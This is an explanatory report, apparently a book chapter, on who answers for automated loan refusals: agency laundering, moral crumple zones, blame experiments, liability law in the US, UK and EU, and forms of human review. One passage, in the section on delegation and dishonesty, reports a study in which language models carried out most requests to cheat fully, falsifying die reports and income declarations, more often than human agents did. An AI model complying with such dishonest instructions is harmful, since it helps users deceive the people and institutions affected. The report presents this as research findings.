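Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call hiding such a choice "agency laundering", after the way criminals mix illegal cash with a shop's takings. In one of their examples, which involves no computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but would like to avoid the anger of the colleagues who teach it. The chair therefore appoints a committee of people known to oppose the subject. When the colleagues complain, the chair replies that the committee decided.

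On their definition, an organisation launders its agency when five conditions hold:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It gives a system, a process or another person a part in causing what happens there.
3. It presents that system or person as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself.
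5. It therefore fails to account properly for events that it is responsible for.

An invented loan case meets all five. Suppose a bank's managers want to stop making loans below €2,000, which barely cover their costs, but the bank has publicly promised to serve poorer customers. The managers buy a scoring model and have the supplier add a heavy penalty for small loans. People who apply for €1,000 then receive a letter attributing their rejection to an "objective risk assessment". They conclude that they are poor risks, although the bank didn't want their business. One of them might spend a year paying off debts to improve their score, even though the bank rejected them because the loan was too small.

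The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the department chair had set up the committee out of a belief in democratic decisions, the chair would have had nothing to hide, even if the vote was predictable. Likewise, the bank could use the same model honestly if its letter said it no longer made loans below €2,000.

A mortgage lender that tells an applicant only that Fannie Mae's software turned her down comes close to using the software to hide its responsibility. The lender could still have made the loan and kept the risk, so the refusal is partly its choice.

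*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes how an organisation can treat a system's margin of error as a fixed property of the machine, and then blame the machine for every error within that margin. A lender could excuse all its wrong refusals by saying that no model is perfect, even though many result from the approval cut-off its managers chose.

Rubel and colleagues think their definition allows an organisation to launder its agency without meaning to, though they leave the question open. The customer service representative who blamed the algorithm for Jamie Hansson's low Apple Card limit may have believed what she was told. The bank's intention affects how harshly we should judge it, but either way Hansson could not question the people who had designed the system.

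### The Houston teachers

Rubel and colleagues find a clear public example in the school district of Houston, Texas, which used software called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS estimates teachers' effectiveness from their students' test scores. Each teacher's score depends on everyone else's, so the district could not recalculate one without redoing them all, at great cost. A teacher who thought her score was wrong had no practical way to prove it.

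The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of student progress. Rubel and colleagues answer that even if EVAAS did measure progress reliably, this would not justify the dismissals, because students' progress is not the same as their teacher's contribution to it. The American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies found teachers had only a marginal effect on such test scores. The district still told the teachers it dismissed that they were ineffective.

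The district obscured its officials' decision to treat student progress as a measure of teaching, though it did not hide its use of the software. Praise for the software's reliability drew attention away from that decision. Rubel and colleagues do not establish how many of the dismissed teachers were good at their jobs, but their charge of laundering does not depend on the number, because the teachers were entitled to know the real grounds for their dismissal even if some of them deserved it.

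A lender makes a similar choice when it scores a graduate by the default rate at her college, as the Massachusetts attorney general alleged Earnest did. If the lender told her only that its model was accurate, she would never learn that someone had chosen to judge her by whether other people from her college repaid their loans. A private bank owes an explanation mainly to the people it refuses, while a school district also owes one to the public, because it acts on the public's behalf.

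Officials can use a score without shifting responsibility onto it. A Wisconsin judge saw a computer-generated risk score before sentencing Eric Loomis. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given reasons independent of the score, but it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether or for how long to imprison someone. Rubel and colleagues accept that a judge might invent reasons to fit the score. A loan officer who writes her reasons after seeing a red light could do the same, but she would at least have to defend them as her own.

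### The person nearest the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes blame that falls on a person who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, according to an account of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnographic research. A person is in a moral crumple zone if they played a visible part in a harm, had little control over its cause, and take more blame than that control justifies.

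*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a fatal crash in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car in Arizona failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She may have deserved some blame, since watching the road was her job, but the worry is that her failure was easier to see than the decisions of the people who built and tested the car.

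A bank could put a loan officer in the same position. Suppose she must confirm 160 automated refusals in an eight-hour shift, one every three minutes. Her screen shows a red light and a missing income, but no letters from the applicant. The bank questions any officer who overrides more than 2 per cent of refusals, so she can override about three a day without being questioned. She confirms the refusal of the man with the severance pay. When a newspaper reports the case, the bank says that an experienced employee checked his application, and it gives her a formal warning.

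*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) offers a test of whether such blame is fair. If the best an operator can do is always follow the system, she contributes nothing of her own, and her causal responsibility for the result is zero. The test would not excuse an officer who had the severance agreement, time to read it and authority to approve the loan, because she could contribute something the software lacks.

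The bank's reply to the newspaper also launders its agency, because it presents the officer's signature as a real check and so hides the role of the managers who set her workload. Rubel and colleagues note that a person can be used this way as well as a machine. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) applies its title to reassuring talk of a "human in the loop" that leaves out what the human can actually do. It quotes the researcher Ben Green's warning that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid answering for the harm.

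### Whether people are less honest through a machine

Managers may find it easier to do something they would be ashamed of if a machine carries it out. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 13 experiments. In the basic task, people watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a program do it. They instructed the program by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing example data for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

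In the first experiment, which had 597 participants, about 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules, 50 per cent of those who chose examples and 15 per cent of those who set the dial. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The researchers think honesty was lowest with the examples and the dial because these let people obtain a false report without spelling out the lie.

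The size of the fall in honesty depends partly on how the researchers counted dishonesty. People who used the dial counted as at least partly dishonest if they moved it even one notch from "maximize accuracy", while people who wrote rules counted as dishonest only if they entered a false number. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead, so the counting method does not explain the whole effect.

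The dial resembles an instruction to a lending model to maximise profit, and the examples resemble records of past loans. But seeking a profit on loans is not a lie in the way that a false die report plainly is. The closest match in lending is a manager who would never write "refuse people from this district" but sets a profit target that she expects to have that effect. She would also risk far more than the participants, who could earn at most 60 cents and faced no regulator.

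The later experiments used written instructions and compared human agents with language models. In the die task, people did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. In an income-declaration task, with a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross, people intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents 85 per cent.

The agents themselves differed much more. People carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying, while the language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. The models were GPT-4 and others of its time, and lenders now have reason to use newer ones. An explicit ban on the particular lie also made the models more honest. The result still suggests a drawback of automation that accuracy figures don't measure. Some staff will refuse if a manager asks them to falsify applicants'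 incomes, and a language model may be more likely to comply.

### Whom observers blame

Blaming a machine helps a manager only if other people accept the excuse. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) had 149 people at a German university solve picture puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was a person for some and a program that performed equally well for others. That other participant could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

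After a failure, choosers who had relied on their own answers received an average of €0.85, and those who had delegated to the program received €1.30. Delegating to a person brought no significant gain. The difference of about 44 cents only just reached statistical significance, and a failed puzzle is much less serious than a lost home, so this is modest evidence that delegating to a machine reduces blame. Participants did not take advantage of this effect, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to the program than to a person.

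*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) found that advice to be selfish reduced punishment by about the same amount whether it came from an AI or a human. In the study, 633 American evaluators judged people who had kept money for themselves when they could have shared it with a charity. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 points on punishment, and each point took three from the selfish person. Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points when the person had received no advice, 4.35 when a human had advised selfishness, and 4.33 when an AI had. They held people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's, but did not punish them more.

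These people made the final choice themselves, so they are more like a loan officer who receives a recommendation than a bank that automates its refusals. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on lending itself, in which 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. In the scenarios, an audit found the pair responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay.

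Participants divided responsibility between a bank employee and the employee's partner, either an AI or a human colleague, on a scale from 0 to 100. The employee's share was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner than with a human one. When participants imagined that they were the employee in a discrimination case, they gave themselves about 48 points with the AI and 41 with a colleague. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to a belief that AI has less freedom to act. But participants could not blame the bank's managers or the software's supplier, so the experiments do not show that people would still blame the employee if they could blame the bank.

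People seem to take an employee's lack of control into account when they know about it. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 people one of three versions of a legal decision that had gone wrong. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI had only organised documents, and at 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis and the reviewer had mainly checked for obvious procedural errors. The versions differed in several ways at once, so we cannot tell which difference mattered most. A loan applicant who has only a signed refusal letter would not know how the employee and the AI had divided the work.

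The person harmed can also be blamed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to a harm, such as a leaked manuscript. About 36 per cent of those in the analysis put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

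One participant assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI could no longer be blamed, the same participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The company's share fell even though the AI was its own system. In 73 per cent of the cases where people had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Part of this happens whenever people scale up the remaining shares in proportion. After allowing for that, blame still shifted away from the company in 27 per cent of cases.

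None of the cases involved a loan, but the result is a warning for online lending, where applicants enter their own data. The man with the severance pay would have typed a zero in the income field because the form had no better option, and someone looking for a human mistake might have blamed him.

### Naming someone in advance

Kiener suggests that a senior employee could volunteer to answer for automated refusals. This would work against agency laundering, because applicants could ask that person for the bank's reasons, but only if the person knew them. In the small-loans case, the employee would have to be able to say that the managers had stopped making these loans because they brought in too little money. A spokesperson who knew only the applicants' scores would repeat the misleading letter, and appointing her would serve the same purpose as the department chair's committee.

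Naming a responsible person can also create a scapegoat. Suppose the bank names its head of customer reviews, who can reopen individual files but cannot change the form or the income rule. She reports the problem with early retirees three times, and the managers postpone fixing it. When the newspaper calls, the bank can blame her. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether a role requires too much of the person who holds it or conflicts with their other duties. If the bank also pays her a bonus for closing complaints quickly, she has such a conflict, and blaming her for the result would be unfair.

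The bank should therefore name someone who can change the cut-off, correct the form and suspend the system, such as the head of lending. That person also needs to hear about problems, including the cases that advisers remove from automated processing. Rules that require financial firms to name accountable managers also risk creating scapegoats if those managers lack these powers.

Records can protect junior staff if the bank reads them before blaming anyone. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing emergencies, recommends logging both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. A bank's log could show that the officer had three minutes and no severance agreement, and that the head of reviews had sent three warnings.

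Naming one responsible person at the bank is not enough when another company sets the standards for its loans. The head of lending at an American mortgage lender could explain why it relies on Fannie Mae's software, but not why Fannie Mae tightened its risk standards in June 2026. An applicant who fell just short of the new standard would need someone at Fannie Mae to answer for the change.

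## Who must answer in law for a wrong decision

An applicant who fell just short of the new standard could rarely sue Fannie Mae for tightening it. Legal liability, meaning a duty to pay, repair a harm or accept a penalty, can be missing even when someone was plainly at fault. Several companies are usually involved in a refusal, and liability depends largely on which laws apply to each of them.

### The parties to one refusal

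Suppose a woman looks for a car loan through a comparison app. The app sends her details to a bank, which buys her credit score from a credit bureau and feeds it into a model it licenses from a software vendor. The result does not meet the cut-off that the head of lending approved, so the bank refuses her. Her score was low because the bureau had put another person's missed payments in her file.

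| Party | Main duties to the applicant | Main duties to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Not to discriminate unlawfully; to give reasons or information about the decision | To comply with the law even where a supplier does the work |
| Credit bureau | To investigate disputed entries and correct errors | To handle data lawfully; in the EU, sometimes to answer for the score as a decision |
| Model vendor | Usually none directly | Few, unless financial regulators supervise it |
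| Broker or app | Not to discriminate when referring applicants | To meet licensing and conduct rules |
| Senior managers | Usually none directly | In the UK, to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches |

In the United States, the duties under Regulation B depend on who counts as a creditor. A creditor is anyone who, in the ordinary course of business, regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms of the credit. The bank is clearly a creditor. A broker or app that only refers applicants is also a creditor under the bans on discriminating against applicants and discouraging them, but it doesn't have to explain the bank's refusal. A vendor that licenses a model and never sees an application would normally fall outside the definition. The status of a technology company that runs the model itself and whose recommendations the bank always accepts is less clear, since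 it arguably takes part in every decision.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bank must tell the woman which bureau supplied the report and that she can get a free copy and dispute its contents. If she disputes something, the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days and remove anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. But the Act only requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, so an error is not automatically a breach. A successful dispute also does not oblige the bank to reopen her application, so she would have to apply again, and someone else might have bought the car by then.

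The bank's notice must also state that the credit bureau did not make the decision. That statement could be legally wrong in the EU, because under the SCHUFA judgment a bureau itself makes an automated decision when lenders draw strongly on its score.

### Duties a lender cannot pass to a supplier

A bank can pay another company to build its model, check documents or write its refusal letters, but the bank remains responsible for complying with the law. The three main federal banking regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, applied this principle in joint guidance on third parties in June 2023. They expect a bank to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, keep the right to audit it, monitor its work and plan for the relationship to end. The FCA takes the same position in Britain. Lewis Silkin's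 *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises it as a rule that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models.

The main reason for the principle is that the applicant chose the bank and has no contract with its suppliers. If the duties passed to whichever supplier did the work, a bank could escape them by hiring a small company with no money to pay claims.

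The bank can still recover some of its costs from the supplier. Suppose a faulty update puts false reasons into 2,000 refusal letters, and the bank spends €50 correcting each one, or €100,000 in total. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to the annual licence fee of €60,000, the bank bears the other €40,000, which gives it a reason to test the next update before using it. The contract does not change the applicants' rights.

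Under this principle, lenders keep their duties but suppliers gain none, which can leave an applicant with nobody to sue over a supplier's error. In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, an Arizona couple tried to refinance their home after an earlier short sale, a sale for less than they owed on the mortgage. Fannie Mae's software, Desktop Underwriter, wrongly treated the short sale as a foreclosure, which counted more against them. They sued Fannie Mae under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that Fannie Mae was not a credit bureau under the Act because it had supplied a tool that lenders used to evaluate borrowers. The lenders remained responsible for their own decisions, but they had not written the software and could not correct it.

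European data protection law can apply to the supplier, but the result may be just as awkward for the applicant. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the Austrian data protection authority found the credit bureau KSV1870 had no valid legal basis for its automated decisions, while Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy company that used its scores, did. The company persuaded the authority that it needed automation to conclude its contracts. It argued that checking 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 18 full-time employees. That is roughly right for 6,000 applications, but 10,000 would need about 30 people. A customer could therefore have a valid complaint against the bureau but not against the company that relied on its score.

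### What American regulators expect of models

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the other two regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, banks should normally validate a model before first using it, compare its predictions with what later happens, and have it reviewed by independent experts with enough influence to get it changed. The same principles apply to a vendor's model. If the vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should still learn how the model works in outline and what data went into it, and test its results.

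This would help the bank find a model that approves too many people who default. It would do much less to uncover wrong refusals, because the bank has no outcomes to compare when it never makes the loan. The regulators also define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a wrong refusal costs the bank only the profit it would have made, which never appears in its accounts.

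The definition of a model also leaves out simple rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. The German income rule that decided the case of the man with the severance pay would probably fall outside the guidance if an American bank used it. The guidance also excludes AI agents and generative AI, including the language models that draft credit memos, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage these tools under their general risk controls. The regulators planned to ask for comments on how banks use them, but had not done so when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared in July.

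The guidance isn't binding either. The regulators state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. An applicant can't sue over the guidance, but it helps her indirectly, because a bank that has documented and tested its model will find it easier to trace an error once she complains.

### Named managers in Britain

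British regulators can also penalise individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, can act against the manager.

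The two regulators have declined to create a separate senior role for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mostly on the heads of operations and risk, but doubts that a manager in charge of credit applications could escape responsibility by blaming them. That reduces the danger of scapegoating. A head of customer reviews who reported a faulty income rule three times would have a good defence, while the managers who postponed fixing it would have to explain why the delay was reasonable.

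Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after advisers warned that it would unavoidably fail in some cases. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95 per cent of cases the customer gets the same outcome as before, but in the other 5 per cent the tool fails and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the question open under the present rules.

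With 10,000 customers, 500 would suffer serious harm so that 9,500 could get a quicker answer. Approving the tool might still be reasonable if the manager expected far fewer failures, or had a way to find and correct them quickly. Keeping the tool unchanged would be much harder to defend once monitoring had revealed the harm to those 500 customers. What counts as a reasonable step can therefore change between launch and the first complaints, even though the software stays the same.

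The firm itself is subject to the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that requires it to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The Duty doesn't oblige anyone to lend, but *Look before you leap*, from the CCTA, a trade association of British lenders, warns that overly rigid AI criteria may exclude people who could manage a loan, contrary to the Duty's aim. Once advisers have reported that the software misreads early retirees, further harm to such customers is foreseeable.

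On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had relied on vendors' assurances without testing them. Others had introduced AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them, so staff had no clear route for reporting a problem. One firm had to redesign a product because the model behind it was retired.

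The FCA created no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). But the FCA's publication covers generative AI, tools from outside suppliers and tools that staff use to support their own decisions, so it includes a model that only drafts credit memos. On this point the British approach is broader than the American guidance. It will probably last for some time, because the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on AI in retail finance, left both sets of rules unchanged, as A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* explains.

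These duties are owed to the regulators. An applicant cannot sue a senior manager under the regime, and the FCA decided against letting individuals sue firms for breaches of the Consumer Duty. The applicant can complain to the lender and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman can order compensation for unfair treatment but generally leaves the decision whether to lend to the lender's commercial judgement.

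### Damages in the European Union

Article 82 of the GDPR lets anyone, including a loan applicant, claim compensation for financial or other damage caused by a company's breach of the regulation. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that the claimant must show damage and a causal link as well as a breach, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness.

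In credit cases, it is often hard to prove that a score determined the decision. In July 2025 the higher regional court in Munich, OLG München (2025), considered a man's attempt to stop a credit bureau from scoring him automatically. It held that he could not rely on Article 22 unless he showed that a company's decision about him had depended entirely, or at least decisively, on the score. An applicant usually knows only that the bank refused, and the bureau may not know how the bank used the score. A right to an explanation therefore matters for compensation as well as for correcting mistakes, because the explanation may be the only evidence of why the bank refused.

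Some claimants have succeeded. A court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home and getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. In another case, the first court awarded €5,000 to a man whom a company had unlawfully reported to SCHUFA. An appeal court dismissed his claim, but the Federal Court of Justice revived it in May 2025, according to the judgment published by the legal research service Omnilex (2025). Such sums might cover the trouble of correcting a credit file but would hardly make up for the loss of a home.

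The man with the severance pay might have no claim under the GDPR. The bank's record that he had no salary was correct, and if the bank had a legal basis for automating its decision, offered the required safeguards and explained the refusal properly, it would have broken no obvious rule.

Two other EU measures would not help him much. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. That would have made proof easier in the Munich case. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after member states and the Parliament failed to agree on it. Even if it had passed, national law would still have decided which losses count, and German law generally doesn't compensate purely financial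 loss caused by carelessness.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Under its recitals, purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Losing a flat or paying a higher interest rate elsewhere because a bank refused a loan is a financial loss. The Directive does count medically recognised psychological harm as injury, so a refused applicant who became ill might try to use it. She would have to show that the scoring software was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and a wrong credit score does not fit that test well.

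### Two penalties over automated credit

Regulators have won fines or settlements from lenders more readily than refused applicants have won damages. The student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts announced on 10 July 2025. Earnest had used AI underwriting models since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

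*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that Earnest scored applicants by the default rate at their college, automatically refused some because of their immigration status and sent inaccurate refusal notices. Earnest also allegedly trained models on arbitrary decisions by its own staff and never tested its models for disparate impact. National Law Review adds that the staff's process for overriding the models allegedly lacked proper oversight.

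The federal Department of Education calculates the college default rates that Earnest used. Earnest would have had to answer for using them even if they were accurate, which is the rule about suppliers applied to data. The company agreed to drop that variable and the immigration rule, set up a governance structure for its AI, and report regularly to the attorney general. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

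The Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company's software had refused credit cards to several creditworthy customers, and the company did not give them adequate information when they asked why. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures, and the company accepted it. In 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 for a similar failure to explain an automated card refusal, as BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023) reports.

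Both German penalties were for failing to explain the decision. A company that refused the same creditworthy people but explained its decisions clearly might have paid nothing. The payments in Hamburg and Massachusetts went to the authorities. They give other lenders a reason to take care, but they don't compensate the refused applicants or reopen their applications.

### When a wrong refusal breaks no rule

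Lenders are generally free to choose their borrowers. If a bank uses accurate data, avoids unlawful discrimination and gives its true reasons, an applicant it refuses has no legal claim merely because she would have repaid. The woman who missed four car payments is in that position, and the man with the severance pay may be too. Lawmakers could make lenders liable for carelessness, make them liable for every wrong refusal, or require them to reconsider their decisions.

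Fault liability would require a bank to compensate applicants it refused through carelessness. This fits the severance case best if advisers had already reported the problem. Even then, the man would have to find out what the bank knew, and his claim might be worth less than the cost of a lawyer. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have dealt with some of these difficulties, but a law for lending would also have to let applicants recover financial losses.

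Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. If the law made a lender pay €500 for every wrong refusal, the lender in the example of 1,000 applicants would owe about €80,000, because about 160 of the 200 people it refused would have repaid. But nobody could identify those 160, so a court could only award each refused applicant a share of the €500 in proportion to their chance of repaying. The woman with a 25 per cent risk of default would receive €375. She could collect the same amount from every lender that refused her, and people who never wanted a loan could apply just to collect compensation.

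The lender would also change its cut-off. Lending to someone who repays would earn it €600 and save it the €500 payment, so its break-even risk would rise from 9.1 per cent to 1,100/7,100, or about 15.5 per cent. It would approve more applicants who repay but also more who default, and it would probably raise its interest rates to cover the cost. Lawmakers who think lenders give too little weight to the people they refuse can address the cut-off more directly, without paying people for applying.

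Strict liability makes more sense for false records. The woman whose file contained someone else's missed payments can prove the error, and the bureau can prevent it more easily than she can. If the bureau had to compensate her without proof of carelessness, it would have a stronger reason to check that names and addresses match. The severance case is harder to classify because "no current income" was true of the man's salary but misleading about his means.

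Under a duty to reconsider, a refused applicant could send the lender new facts or point out an error, and the lender would have to reopen the file within a fixed time and decide again on the corrected information. The duty would apply whether or not the lender was at fault, and without anyone having to know whether the applicant would have repaid. EU law already gives some applicants a version of this through rights to human review, while the American dispute procedure requires only the credit bureau, not the lender, to look again.

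Reviews would cost the lender little. If 20 of the 200 refused applicants asked for one and each review took €30 of an employee's time, the lender would spend €600. A loan to someone with a 3 per cent risk of default earns it €402 on average, so finding two such applicants among the 20 would recover the money. The lender could offer reviews voluntarily, but it has little reason to expect this gain if it never learns which refusals were wrong.

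Under the duty, the woman with the missed payments would still get no loan if the lender confirmed her risk. The duty would also do little for people who don't ask, unless a lender that found a faulty rule had to reopen the other refusals the rule had caused. Where a correct decision comes too late, fault liability could help by making the lender pay if it ignored the new facts or missed the deadline. If the man sent in his severance agreement and the bank left it unread for six weeks while the seller found another buyer, he could prove the breach with two dated letters, without showing how the software worked.

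## What counts as meaningful human review

A bank could meet any deadline for reconsidering a refusal by having an employee open a letter from an applicant with severance pay, look again at the system's red light and confirm the refusal within a minute. A person would have looked at his case, but the review could not have helped him. A useful review needs a purpose and a reviewer who is in a position to achieve it.

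### Five places for a person

A lender can involve people in loan decisions in five ways. They can decide every case, or only the doubtful ones, as analysts at German banks do with yellow files. They can review the software's refusals on request. They can monitor results in bulk, for example by checking each month which kinds of applicants the bank turns down. Or they can approve the model and its cut-off before the bank uses them. Monitoring and approval are forms of human oversight but not of human review, because nobody examines an individual case.

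Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often require a person without specifying what the person is for. They call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator sees that software handles unusual cases badly and adds a person who handles them well, expecting to combine their strengths, but overlooks how the software changes the person's job. A loan officer who used to interview applicants may now watch a screen for rare mistakes, and people find it hard to stay alert for long when doing that.

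Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a person might serve. Four matter most to a refused applicant: correcting errors, giving reasons, showing respect and taking responsibility. The table shows the most a person can achieve at each place.

| Place | Correcting errors | Giving reasons | Showing respect | Taking responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding every case | Any error visible in the file | For each decision | To every applicant | For each decision |
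| Deciding doubtful cases | Only in cases the system flags | For those decisions | To those applicants | For those decisions |
| Reviewing on request | Errors that applicants report | For the reviewed decision | To those who ask | For the review |
| Monitoring in bulk | Patterns across many cases | For the system's overall results | Indirectly | For faults left uncorrected |
| Approving model and cut-off | Faults that testing reveals | For the rules | Indirectly | For the risk accepted |

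### Which purpose each place can serve

Human review at a single point in the process won't suit every kind of error. Some errors are in the data, such as when a credit bureau puts another person's missed payments in an applicant's file. The applicant can spot this, so review on request may be enough if the lender tells her what the file contains.

In other cases the data are right but the conclusion doesn't fit the circumstances. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. The severance case is similar, since the man really had no salary but could still repay. Someone who knows the applicant's circumstances has to correct this kind of error, either before the refusal or when the applicant asks for a review. But if staff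 adjust every result to the individual, the bank loses the benefit of treating similar applicants alike.

Bias is easier to detect by monitoring many decisions than by reviewing a single file. The lender Earnest allegedly used the default rate of applicants' colleges to score them. An officer reviewing one of those applications might find nothing odd, while someone comparing thousands of refusals could notice that Black applicants did worse because of that variable. An officer who knows about the bias can still correct its effect on one applicant.

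A person can also give reasons for a decision, but only if they understand it. Crootof and colleagues warn that the explanation is otherwise a rationalisation after the fact. They cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A bank might therefore be tempted to add an employee just to make refusals more acceptable, even if the employee's explanations are untrue. The managers who approved the income rule could explain the reasons for it better than an officer who only applies it.

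One argument for human review is that it shows respect for the applicant. This is most plausible when reviewers do something for the applicant, such as listening to new facts or letting them contest the result, which also requires the power to act on what the applicant says. If a person's presence alone made the decision more humane, even a one-minute confirmation would count as respect, which is hard to believe.

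Crootof and colleagues hold that a person may fairly take responsibility for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Power alone isn't enough. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering without realising it. The Navy charged him with homicide, while the people who developed and deployed the system faced no known consequences. A loan officer who can approve anyone but never sees applicants' letters also has power without enough information.

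Some of the other purposes concern the lender more than the applicant. Staff can take over when the software fails, though the fully automated car lenders in Khoei's study had no underwriters to do this. A person can also slow a process down on purpose, which is a poor reason to keep a tenant waiting for an overdraft but a good reason to have a manager approve a new cut-off before it affects thousands of people. And a person may be there only to preserve a job, or to show that the bank has done something about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in such positions serve that last purpose.

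### Control without a person in every case

A bank that relies on monitoring and approval leaves individual cases to the software, so it is not obvious that people still control the outcome. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that people can have control in such cases. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely.

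They start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so the process behind their behaviour does not respond to reasons in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to people and machines acting together, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

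1. Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each result. A person's presence also doesn't guarantee that a system meets the conditions, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has very little control.

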